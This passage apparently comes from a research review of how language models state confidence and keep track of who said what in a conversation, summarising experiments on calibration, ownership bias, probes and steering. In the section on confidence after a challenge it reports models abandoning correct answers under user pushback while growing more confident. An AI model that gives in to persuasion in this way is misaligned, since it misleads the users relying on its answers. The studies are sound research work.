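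In short sessions with feedback, Llama 3.3 tended to give its wrong answers higher confidence ratings than its right ones. A program that used a single confidence cut-off could therefore have accepted a less accurate set of answers than one that ignored the ratings. This doesn't prove that Llama 3.3 lost insight into its own answers as its source discrimination improved, because a tendency to give higher ratings to one of the two answers could produce the same AUC. A fairer test would use longer sessions with a known context length, and feedback that doesn't name the source during the word pairs.

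## Confidence over long conversations and about a model's own answers

In the word-pair experiment, models had to say where a word came from. Most experiments on longer conversations instead use a factual question, vary the conversation around it, and measure the model's confidence in its answer. These experiments can show whether confidence tracks accuracy as a conversation gets longer, and whether it changes with things irrelevant to the answer, such as who appears to have written it. They can't show whether confidence in a source stays informative after a delay.

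### Confidence as clues arrive

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, gave models clues one at a time. In one guessing game, they told the model that a city was in Asia, then that it was inland, then that its climate was tropical. After each clue, the model guessed the city and they measured its confidence in the guess. They fixed the clues in advance, so every model saw the same conversations. They ran the same test with a second guessing game and two sets of quiz questions, using two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

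They wanted confidence to match accuracy at each stage of the conversation and to rise as the clues accumulate. They measured the match by averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy over the stages. They measured the rise with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of turns in a conversation and is 1 if confidence always rises, 0 if it has no trend and −1 if it always falls. The table shows the results for confidence that the models stated as a number from 0 to 100, in the city game and in one of the quizzes.

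| Model | City game: accuracy | Gap (points) | Tau | Quiz: accuracy | Gap (points) | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 75 | −0.07 | 36% | 51 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19% | 66 | 0.17 | 48% | 39 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 49 | 0.27 | 27% | 50 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 16% | 67 | 0.53 | 47% | 43 | 0.73 |

Accuracy in the city game is low because the first few clues fit many cities. Confidence ratings should also be low at that stage, but the models' ratings were already high. They still usually rose with more clues, and in the quiz they rose in all four models. So the models were badly overconfident, but in most cases their confidence responded to the evidence.

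Neither measure shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones at the same stage.

The wording of the confidence question made a large difference. Zhang, Yang and colleagues asked the models whether their answer was true, and separately whether the clues so far were sufficient to establish it as the only correct answer. In both cases, they used the probability of "yes" as the confidence. For the larger Llama model in the city game, the average gap was 80 points with the first question and 5 with the second. The second question worked less well for the larger Qwen model, which still had a gap of 28 points. Nobody seems to have tested a similar question about sources, such as asking the model whether the conversation contains a message in which the owner gave the figure of 340, instead of asking how sure it is that the owner gave it.

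#### More turns without more information

Confidence might rise just because the conversation is getting longer. To check, Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced the latest clue with an empty exchange, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes". The empty exchange lowered stated confidence by 0.7 points and a real clue raised it by 3.5, averaged over the four models, both guessing games and the two ways of asking for a rating. An extra turn didn't inflate the ratings in general, but real clues had only a weak effect. In the city game, a real clue lowered Qwen2.5 7B's rating by 9 points.

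This test covers one short, empty turn, so it provides little evidence about a conversation of sixty messages, where the relevant clue may be far back.

In another comparison, a short summary of the clues replaced the whole conversation. Accuracy hardly changed, but stated confidence did. In the city game, the larger Llama model's average rating rose from 81 to 88, while the smaller one's fell from 87 to 73. Software that summarises old messages to save space could therefore change how sure a model sounds without changing how often it is right.

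### Confidence after a challenge

The clues in these games were always helpful. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, studied users who push back. They asked three small open models factual questions, then replied to each answer with messages meant to persuade the model to change it, continuing until the model abandoned its first answer.

Their main measure was expected calibration error, which is the difference between average confidence and accuracy within groups of answers with similar confidence, averaged across the groups. The table gives this error for the models' stated confidence in their first answer and in their second, after one challenge.

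| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% → 42% | 15% → 32% | 42% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44% → 58% | 20% → 35% | 34% → 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26% → 31% | 15% → 20% | 48% → 47% |

The error rose in eight of the nine cases. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, marked the answers, so some marks are probably wrong. Marking errors would explain the rise only if they were more common after the challenge.

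Calibration got worse partly because the models abandoned right answers far more often than they corrected wrong ones. A model that gave in but rated its confidence low would have stayed calibrated. Zhang, Li and colleagues analyzed Llama more closely, measuring its confidence from the average probability of the answer's tokens. On average, in 23.7% of the conversations where this confidence rose after the challenge, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

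The researchers also remeasured the token probabilities of answers from later turns, giving the model only the original question before each answer. For Llama's second answers on TriviaQA, removing the rest of the conversation reduced the calibration error from 26% to 8%. The questions and answers were the same, so difficulty can't explain the difference. The user's argument had raised the new answer's token probability without making the answer more likely to be right. Removing the conversation might not improve the calibration of stated confidence as much.

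#### The proposed remedy

Zhang, Li and colleagues propose MTCal, which adds a small neural network that calculates a confidence score from the language model's internal state, instead of using the confidence the model states. During training, the target for each score is the share of right answers among responses from the same turn that had similar confidence. With MTCal, the calibration error after the first challenge was between 2% and 9% in all nine cases.

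Much of this improvement could come from learning how often models are wrong after a challenge. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, also improves when ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. On all of Llama's TriviaQA answers, MTCal's Brier score was 20.0%, only slightly better than the 22.2% for plain token probabilities. Answering "50%" every time would score 25%. MTCal's low calibration error therefore shows that it can estimate how many answers in a batch are wrong, but it is much worse at identifying which ones.

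The second method, ConfChat, uses the scores to choose the model's words. It combines each candidate token's probability with its MTCal score and keeps the first turn's candidates as options in later turns, so that a confident first answer is harder to displace. ConfChat kept Llama's accuracy fairly stable under pressure. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't usually give.

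### The same answer under two labels

A model's confidence in an answer can depend on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in an assistant message, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four options.

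The models were more confident when the answer was labeled as their own. On average, the difference was 16 percentage points when the experimenters measured confidence by the probability of "true", 18 when the model gave a percentage, and 27 when it chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". The difference ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model's percentages to 46 for the larger Qwen model's phrases. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the corresponding differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

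Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. It contrasts with the better-known tendency of models to agree with users, which should have led them to favor the user's answers.

The role marker and the wording changed together, because the first version asked about "your answer" and the second about "the answer". The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the role marker or the word "your" had the larger effect.

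Every model also had to judge all four options, so most of the answers labelled as its own were ones it wouldn't have chosen. Some extra confidence would be reasonable given the label, because if a model usually picks the right option, its choice of an option is evidence that the option is right. The label was false, so the model didn't actually have this evidence. But the average differences were still between 7 and 20 points when the list of options was removed and the models judged a single answer.

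#### Lower ratings or better ratings

Presenting answers as the user's also improved calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend it as a simple remedy for overconfidence. But three quarters of the MMLU answers were wrong by design, so almost any reduction in confidence would have helped. When confidence was given as a percentage, calibration error fell by 17.9 points on average and confidence fell by 18.1. When it was given as a phrase, they fell by 26.1 and 26.8. Subtracting a fixed amount from every rating could have worked about as well.

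In some models, the ratings also seem to have become more informative when the answers were labelled as the user's. When Qwen3 4B used phrases to rate answers labelled as its own, its Brier score was 0.48, about what it would have got by rating every option 79%. When the same answers were labelled as the user's, its score was 0.06. Rating every option 25%, the true share of right answers, would have scored 0.19, so the ratings under the user label must have separated right answers from wrong ones quite well. Labelling the answers as the model's own apparently kept it from reporting a difference that it could otherwise report.

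### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's earlier answer and disagreement from others affect whether it changes its answer. The main model was Gemma 3 12B, and a typical question asked which of two latitudes belonged to a city. The model answered, received advice from a fictional adviser described as another language model, and then gave a final answer. The experimenters decided whether the adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and told the model the adviser's supposed accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%.

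In half of the conditions, they also hid the model's first answer by replacing it with "xx". This is possible only with a language model, since a person can't be made to forget an answer between two questions. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the two answer letters, so these results don't directly concern stated confidence.

Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32% of the time when it couldn't. When it could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed its mind. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

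Disagreement had the opposite effect, and a stronger one than it deserved. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Bayes' rule gives the confidence it should have left:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The ideal reduction is 17 points. When the first answer was hidden, the model's actual reductions were on average 2.58 times the ideal. At that rate, its confidence would fall 43 points in this example, and it would prefer the other answer. The effect of agreement was only about 10% stronger than the ideal. Even an adviser with 50% accuracy, no better than chance, made the model switch more than half the time unless the model's initial confidence was above about 77%.

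The table shows how far the model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

When the adviser disagreed and the first answer was visible, the two biases largely cancelled out, so confidence was close to the ideal on average. A change to either bias would have moved it away from the ideal.

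Kumaran and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. To test whether the model was just copying its first answer, they gave it a very easy task, picking the even number from a pair, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed this answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying, though it still kept a plainly wrong answer about a quarter of the time. The bias was about as strong when the model had to look up invented cities in a list of 400 in its context, so it doesn't depend on facts stored in the model's parameters.

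The test most relevant to source memory changed only who had supposedly given the first answer. When the experimenters told the model that this answer came from another language model, the bias disappeared. The model changed the answer 33% of the time when the answer was visible and 31% of the time when it was hidden.

Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. However, *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) found that a similar bias in AI agents depended heavily on the prompt and on how much of the context the agent kept, and that it may be weaker in larger models.

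### How a wrong source could change confidence

These experiments suggest that confusion about a source could affect a model's confidence as well as its answer about who made a claim. If a model is more confident in an answer because the answer appears to be its own, then mistaking someone else's claim for its own could make it too confident in that claim. This is an inference, because neither Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues nor Kumaran and colleagues asked the models who had written the answer, and a model might respond to a label without being able to report it.

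Suppose the shop owner had said early on, "Maybe 340 orders a week? I haven't checked." If the assistant later treats 340 as a figure it worked out itself, it might defend the number and give it a high confidence rating. The effect of the opposite mistake, where the assistant makes up the 340 and later attributes it to the owner, is harder to predict. Ownership bias would lower the assistant's confidence in the number. But the assistant could reasonably trust it more, because an owner knows more than a language model about the shop's orders, whereas the user had no such advantage on the exam questions.

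Ownership may also help explain overconfidence after a challenge. A model that gives in to the user writes the new answer in its own message, where it carries the assistant label, and that label could raise the model's confidence in the answer. An experimenter could test this by moving the new answer into a user message before asking for a confidence rating.

The same concern applies to the remedy that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest, because presenting the model's answer as the user's gives it a false source. This does no harm if software does it in a separate request and then discards that request. If the relabelled message stays in the conversation, the record will attribute to the user something they never said.

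Testing the link would require measuring confidence in a claim and confidence in its source in the same conversation, while controlling the role labels.

### Partial knowledge and irrelevant text

A model that has lost some of its knowledge may be more overconfident than one that never had it. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (ICML 2026) compares models whose ability comes from different sources, including smaller models, models with degraded memory and models that answer from supplied evidence. It reports that models are much more overconfident when their parameters hold partial or outdated knowledge than when they have no relevant knowledge or reason from evidence. It also reports that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration.

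An average like "57% correct" could describe a model that knows a little about every item or one that knows some items well and guesses the rest. The two might give very different confidence ratings. But this knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, while the source of a word in a conversation is in the context. A closer parallel would be a conversation summary that keeps a claim but drops some of the details about where it came from. It is an open question whether such partial records produce the same overconfidence.

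Unrelated text in the context can also interfere with a model's answers. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave reasoning models difficult problems on their own, after a long passage of Shakespeare, or after an unrelated problem in the same chat. The models wrote much shorter reasoning when the context contained other material. On a set of graduate-level science questions, adding the Shakespeare passage cut gpt-oss-120b's average reasoning from 10,762 tokens to 3,711, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 58%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's accuracy stayed at 90% on the same test.

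The models saved tokens mostly by doing less checking after they found a possible answer. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from nearly complete reasoning and had Qwen3-32B continue it with different amounts of irrelevant text in its context. The model finished within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text, 26% with 128 tokens of it, and 46% with about 16,000. Words that often introduce a check, such as "wait" and "but", became less common.

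This is a cleaner test of load than the comparison between the two word-pair experiments, because the problem and the reasoning so far stayed the same and only the amount of surrounding text changed. It suggests one way a long conversation could produce confident source errors. A model might settle on "the owner said it" without rechecking the early messages, and its reasoning would then contain no grounds for lowering its rating. This can't have happened in the word-pair experiment, because those models had no room for written reasoning before the delayed questions, but it could affect newer models that reason first. Although gpt-oss-120b had a perfect score in a single short word-pair session, it might do worse with a long, cluttered history.

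### What uncontrolled reports can show

*Trace Mutation* describes models misreporting earlier parts of a dialogue. Like the mix-ups that Dwyer collected, these observations come from ordinary use, with no comparison set up. One clear case in a preserved log is enough to show that the error can happen. It may also reveal a kind of error that an experiment with word pairs would miss, such as getting the speaker right but changing what was said.

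Uncontrolled cases can't show how common the error is, because people rarely write about conversations in which the model remembered everything correctly. These cases are also weak evidence about the cause, because the model may have received a shortened, summarised or wrongly labelled version of the messages on the user's screen. If so, an answer that contradicts the screen may still accurately describe the model's context.

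A confident misreport is also not enough to show that a model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. Showing that requires confidence ratings for accurate reports from the same model, and people have little reason to ask for those when nothing has gone wrong. To test an observation, someone can save the exact text the model received, ask the same question several times in fresh copies of the conversation, and include questions about statements that the model reports correctly.

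### Agreement with the word pairs, and the role of difficulty

In both the conversation studies and the word-pair experiment, confidence often stays high when accuracy is low, and it responds to features that don't make an answer more likely to be right. These included the order of the two options in the word-pair experiment, and a persuasive message or the label on an answer in the conversation studies. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, interprets stated confidence as a sign of how ready a model is to commit to an answer, which would fit both sets of results.

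The agreement is mostly about overconfidence, which is the weak sense of the claim. The clue-by-clue study found that stated confidence usually rose with the evidence. None of these experiments found anything like Llama 3.3's below-chance ratings after feedback, and most measured calibration, which can be poor even when ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

Overconfidence can also arise just because a task is hard. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. Overall, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports the same pattern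 in models, though their confidence changes less with difficulty than people's does.

The effect can occur without a special flaw in self-knowledge. Harder questions lower accuracy directly, but confidence is only loosely tied to accuracy, so it falls by less and the gap between them grows. On easy questions, accuracy rises more than confidence does and ends up higher.

Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the subject by asking models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. The researchers then measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence follows difficulty perfectly and 1 means that it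 doesn't respond at all. The average was 0.73 for ordinary chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence was almost the same whether the range was one year or twenty.

The clue-by-clue results fit this explanation well. Adding the gap to the accuracy in the first table gives a rough average confidence. For the two Llama models, this is 89% and 84% in the city game, and 87% for both in the quiz. Their confidence changed little even though their accuracy more than doubled from one task to the other.

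Difficulty could account for much of the word-pair result in the same way. The delayed source questions were far harder than the immediate ones, so a model whose ratings hardly change with difficulty would look overconfident after the delay even if it had no particular memory problem. (The size of any overconfidence is uncertain, because a 5 on a scale from 1 to 6 doesn't correspond to a definite probability.) Difficulty also lowers sensitivity, which could by itself explain the uninformative ratings of the five models that could barely tell the sources apart.

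Question difficulty can't fully explain the results of the conversation studies. Confidence changed even when the question stayed the same in the studies by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Kumaran and colleagues, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (in their test without the conversation history). In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ruled out difficulty in another way, by having ten models hold 60 debates and privately rate their chances of winning after each round. Only one side can win, however hard the topic is, so two high ratings can't both be justified.

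A similar control would help with source memory. An experimenter could pair a delayed source question with an immediate question that the model gets right equally often, then compare the confidence ratings. If the ratings were equally high and equally uninformative, the delay would matter only because it makes the question harder. If the delayed ratings were worse, memory load would affect confidence separately from difficulty.

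## What models represent internally and what they report

A model's stated confidence may fail to separate right answers from wrong ones because the model has no information that distinguishes them. Or the model may have that information but not use it when it states its confidence. Software could read unused information directly, and training might teach the model to report it, but neither will help if the information is missing.

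Researchers look for such information in a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer, or stage of processing. A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict something from these numbers. If a probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes.

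### An internal signal of accuracy

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used both methods on small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They had each model answer each question 50 times and took the share of correct answers as its accuracy on that question. They then trained a probe to predict this accuracy from the activations at the end of a prompt that asked only for an answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy. A second probe, trained on prompts that asked only for a confidence rating, predicted the rating the model would state.

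A probe has one weight for each activation, so its weights define a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy probe and the confidence probe was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states, and that it is miscalibrated because it fails to read out the accuracy signal.

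The angle is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because two probes can be at right angles and still give readings that always agree. This happens if two activations always hold the same number and each probe reads only one of them. Comparing more directions doesn't remove this weakness, so it also applies to Miao and Ungar's finding that two sets of ten directions, one set for each quantity, were about as far apart as random sets.

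It is more informative to compare a probe with the stated rating on the same answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, did this with Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model's stated confidence had a type 2 AUC of 0.55, and 98% of its ratings were near the top of the scale. Six probes, reading different layers and positions, had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.84. The best one read a middle layer at the last token of the answer. So the activations contained a good deal of information about correctness that the ratings left out. (The probes did have the advantage of training on answers marked right or wrong.)

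#### Steering the rating to match the signal

Miao and Ungar also changed the stated ratings directly. They asked the same questions with 11 different notes in the prompt, which pushed the model towards higher or lower confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings, then averaged the differences over questions to get a direction. They steered the model by adding this direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote a rating. Llama's average rating on maths problems was 45% without steering. It fell to 18% when they subtracted three quarters of the standard amount and rose to 86% when they added the same amount.

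They then combined the two tools. For each question, the probe estimated the model's accuracy, and the software chose the amount of steering that would, on average, make the model state that number. The table shows the results on maths problems, in percent. The fourth column, calculated from the published figures, gives the best Brier score that subtracting the same number from every rating could achieve. This correction can lower the score by at most the square of the calibration error.

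| Model | Calibration error | Brier score, unsteered | Best possible with a fixed subtraction | Brier score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 → 3.7 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 → 3.3 | 15.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 → 10.7 | 16.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

Steering reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6 (Miao and Ungar's text gives 4 to 7). For Llama, the Brier score improved far more than it could have from lowering every rating by the same amount, so the probe must have added information about individual questions. For Qwen, a uniform reduction might have worked almost as well as steering.

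The steered rating is the probe's estimate, which the software makes the model write out. An operator with the probe could display the estimate without steering the model. The experiment therefore shows that the information exists, but not that the model can report it without help. The software also makes the estimate before the model answers, so it applies to the question rather than to a particular answer. If the model answers a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another, both attempts get the same estimate.

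Asking for a rating and a solution in one prompt seemed to worsen the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Miao and Ungar compared the direction in a model's activations that separates high from low confidence with the one that separates high from low accuracy. The cosine between the two directions was 0.26 with a prompt for a rating alone and −0.63 with a prompt for both. They call this the reasoning contamination effect, but the name may mislead. In their published prompt, the model is told to give the rating before the solution, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem therefore changed the activations.

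A model's confidence ratings can improve when it writes out its reasoning first. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it gave an answer and then a rating. Forcing it to reason at length before the final answer made its stated confidence much more reliable. They think the reasoning lets the model explore the range of answers it might give. The delayed questions in the word-pair experiment did not allow such reasoning.

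### When confidence forms

The main evidence on how a model arrives at its rating comes from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026). The paper mostly studies Gemma 3 27B, which was also in the word-pair experiment. On trivia questions, the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.71, so its ratings can be informative under some conditions.

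One experiment tested whether the model works out its confidence only when asked or forms it while answering and retrieves it later. In the prompt, a line break followed the answer, then came instructions for the rating, and a final colon cued the model to write it. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the instructions can't affect the activations at the line break. Any confidence stored there must have formed without a request.

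Several experiments point to the line break as the place of storage:

- Steering the activations at the line break towards high or low confidence raised or lowered the later rating. Steering at the very next token had no effect.
- When the researchers replaced the line break's activations with those from a different question that the model had answered with low confidence, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Replacing them with activations from another high-confidence question had much less effect.
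- They erased the information in the answer by replacing its tokens' activations with averages, which sent the rating to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of the confidence back.

Kumaran and colleagues also blocked attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Preventing the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Preventing it from attending to the line break changed up to 21%. This is good evidence that the final step retrieves something instead of assessing the answer afresh, but most ratings stayed the same. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the instructions in between. They therefore describe retrieval as the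 dominant route but not the only one.

The stored signal contains information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra information as an assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

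However, that assessment didn't make the stated ratings a better guide to correctness than the average token probability. The ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for token probability. Some of the extra information may therefore concern something other than correctness, such as how committed the model is to its answer. Kumaran thinks stated confidence reflects this commitment.

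In all these experiments, the rating came straight after the answer, as it did in the delayed word-pair test, where the model wrote the source and its confidence in one short reply. If confidence forms in the same way in that test, it forms just after the word "external" or "internal", while the evidence about the source is 10 or 20 exchanges earlier. Nobody has checked whether the model uses that evidence when it forms the rating. Researchers could test this by blocking attention from the tokens after the source answer to the original word pair. If the ratings didn't change, the model was probably not using the evidence to form them.

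Retrieval also suggests another drawback of summarising a long conversation. If the model's confidence in an early answer is stored at the token after that answer, replacing the message with a summary removes that signal. When the user later asks how sure the model was, the model has to produce a rating without it.

### Knowledge of the question or of oneself

A probe that predicts a model's accuracy might only be detecting which questions are hard for language models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, examined this in 20 models from several companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model, yes or no, whether it could solve a problem and compared its answers with its performance on six sets of problems.

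On factual questions, models differed in how readily they said they could answer, but they largely agreed on which questions were harder. When one model said it could solve a problem and another said it couldn't, their answers barely helped predict which would do better. A model's judgment of whether it could solve a problem applied about as well to other models as to itself.

Knowing which kinds of questions tend to be hard helps a model rate its confidence on trivia, where obscure questions are easy to recognize, but it helps little with questions about sources. In the word-pair experiment, "sandpaper" is no harder to trace than "sugar", and whether the experimenters supplied the second word depends on how they set up that session. The right level of confidence depends on what the model can find in that conversation. Good confidence ratings on trivia are therefore weak evidence that a model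 could give good ratings for sources.

Moran and Whiting also trained a simple classifier on surface features of the reasoning that models wrote while deciding whether they could solve a problem. On three of the six sets, it predicted success better than the models' own yes or no answers, so the reasoning contained information that those answers didn't use. The comparison favours the classifier somewhat because, like a probe, it learned from marked examples. But unlike a probe, it needed only the written reasoning and no access to activations.

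### A document or the training data

A model can repeat a fact from a document it has just read or from its training. If the document was also in the training data, the text of the answer may be the same either way. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) look for a difference in the model's activations and present their method as a form of reality monitoring.

Researchers ran each model twice on the same task, with and without a short Wikipedia passage in the context. At selected layers, they subtracted one set of activations from the other and reduced each difference to a single number, its position along the direction in which such differences varied most. This gave 10 to 23 numbers per passage, depending on the model. A simple classifier then used these numbers and some measures of the output to predict whether the passage had been in the training data, though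 the output measures contributed almost nothing.

Across nine models, Yu and colleagues' classifier separated passages in the training data from other passages with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.95. Methods based on the probability the model assigns to the passage's text, without the comparison between two runs, scored between 0.55 and 0.60. A classifier that read the activations for the passage, also without the comparison, did better than these methods. Yu and colleagues' classifier outperformed it in seven of the nine models but did worse in both Llama models.

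The classifier detects a difference between two groups of passages, but Yu and colleagues state clearly that the method doesn't identify the source of any particular answer. A model trained on a passage may be able to answer from memory but still use the copy it is given, and one that wasn't trained on the passage may answer from related material it learned elsewhere.

Even as a test of training data, the result may be flawed, because the classifier could partly be distinguishing older material from newer. The passages counted as training data came from Wikipedia before March 2017, and the others came from after February 2018. Yu and colleagues matched passages by topic, which hardly changed the scores, but this doesn't control for date. On another Wikipedia collection, MIMIR, the method scored between 0.48 and 0.55, which is about chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this failure to a difference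 in origin between that collection's two groups. That explanation is puzzling, since such a difference should normally make the groups easier to tell apart.

A direct test would need answers whose source the experimenter controls. For example, one question could concern an invented fact in a document, which the model could only have got from the context, and another could concern a fact from training, with no document present. The experimenter could then compare the output of a probe that tells these cases apart on new questions with the model's own statement about its source. This distinction between context and training differs from the one in the word-pair experiment, where the user's words and the model's words are both in the context.

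### Another model's memory

In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) created source confusion by linking two copies of the same model. As a model reads text, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token in a key-value cache for later use. Some systems let one model read another model's cache instead of exchanging text with it.

In Xu's experiment, each copy read a private card about choosing a delivery service. One card might list fastest delivery as the priority and a $6 surcharge on Thursdays, while the other might list highest reliability as the priority and omit the surcharge. Xu then gave the second copy, the receiver, access to the first copy's cache as well as its own.

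The receiver gave the right surcharge every time, so the partner's information had arrived. But when Xu asked which priority the receiver had been assigned, it gave the partner's priority in 49% of its answers, in both Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. It never made this error without the link. A receiver that ignored which priority belonged to whom would make it about half the time. The partner's card named its owner, and rewriting the card in the third person ("Participant Lambda was assigned...") made little difference.

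The position of the cache mattered more than the name. A cache records each token's position in the text, and the partner's tokens at first had the same positions as the receiver's own. Xu moved the partner's cache to positions before the receiver's text, without changing any words. The error fell to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama.

Even in Qwen, the receiver hadn't learned to tell whose priority was whose. When Xu asked for the partner's priority, the share of correct answers fell after the move from 17% to 13% in Qwen and from 41% to 32% in Llama. Moving the cache made the receiver less likely to mention the partner's priority in answer to either question. Anyone who measured only the first error would have mistaken this for better source memory.

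#### The copy of the receiver's own memory

Xu also asked the receiver whether another participant's memory had been inserted into its own, with four options from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Qwen answered yes 96.1% of the time when the link gave the partner's cache double weight, compared with 1.1% without a link. From these two figures alone, the model would seem to detect inserted memory almost perfectly.

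In a further control, Xu had the partner read the receiver's card instead of its own, so the linked cache was a copy of the receiver's memory and contained nothing foreign. Qwen still said yes in 93.9% of answers. Its answer depended on whether there was a second cache, and hardly at all on whose memory it held. Across both models and both positions, the AUC for telling the partner's memory from the copy was between 0.52 and 0.57, barely above chance.

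This AUC measures source discrimination, using the strength of the yes or no as the score. It isn't a type 2 AUC, because Xu didn't ask how sure the receiver was of its answers about priorities. The experiment therefore shows a failure to report a source correctly, but it doesn't test whether confidence would have indicated the error.

Xu didn't train probes on the receiver's activations, so we don't know whether they lacked information about ownership. An ordinary conversation also gives a model more evidence of who said what than a shared cache does. When the partner's message arrived as signed text after the receiver's card, neither model ever claimed the partner's priority as its own. Without the signature, Qwen did so in 15% of answers and Llama still never did. The results suggest that a system in which models share caches should keep its own record of who supplied what, but not that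 models mix up speakers half the time in a short chat.

### Training a model to report its confidence

If a model has information about its accuracy that it doesn't report, training might teach the model to report it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They measured accuracy as the probability the model gave to the right option. Before training, the correlation between stated confidence and this accuracy was 0.04. After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

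This is often a larger improvement than prompting achieves, but not in stated confidence. Before training, the models wrote a number. Afterwards, a probe trained along with the model supplied the prediction. Switching from a written number to a probe may account for some of the gain. The trained models could also no longer answer the questions, so a user would need the original model for answers and the trained one for confidence.

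Yax and colleagues also examined what the training had taught. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed accuracy. Further away, they followed output consistency, which is how strongly the model favours one option over the others:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model puts everything on one option. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A confidence score that follows consistency will then be high even though the answer is almost certainly wrong.

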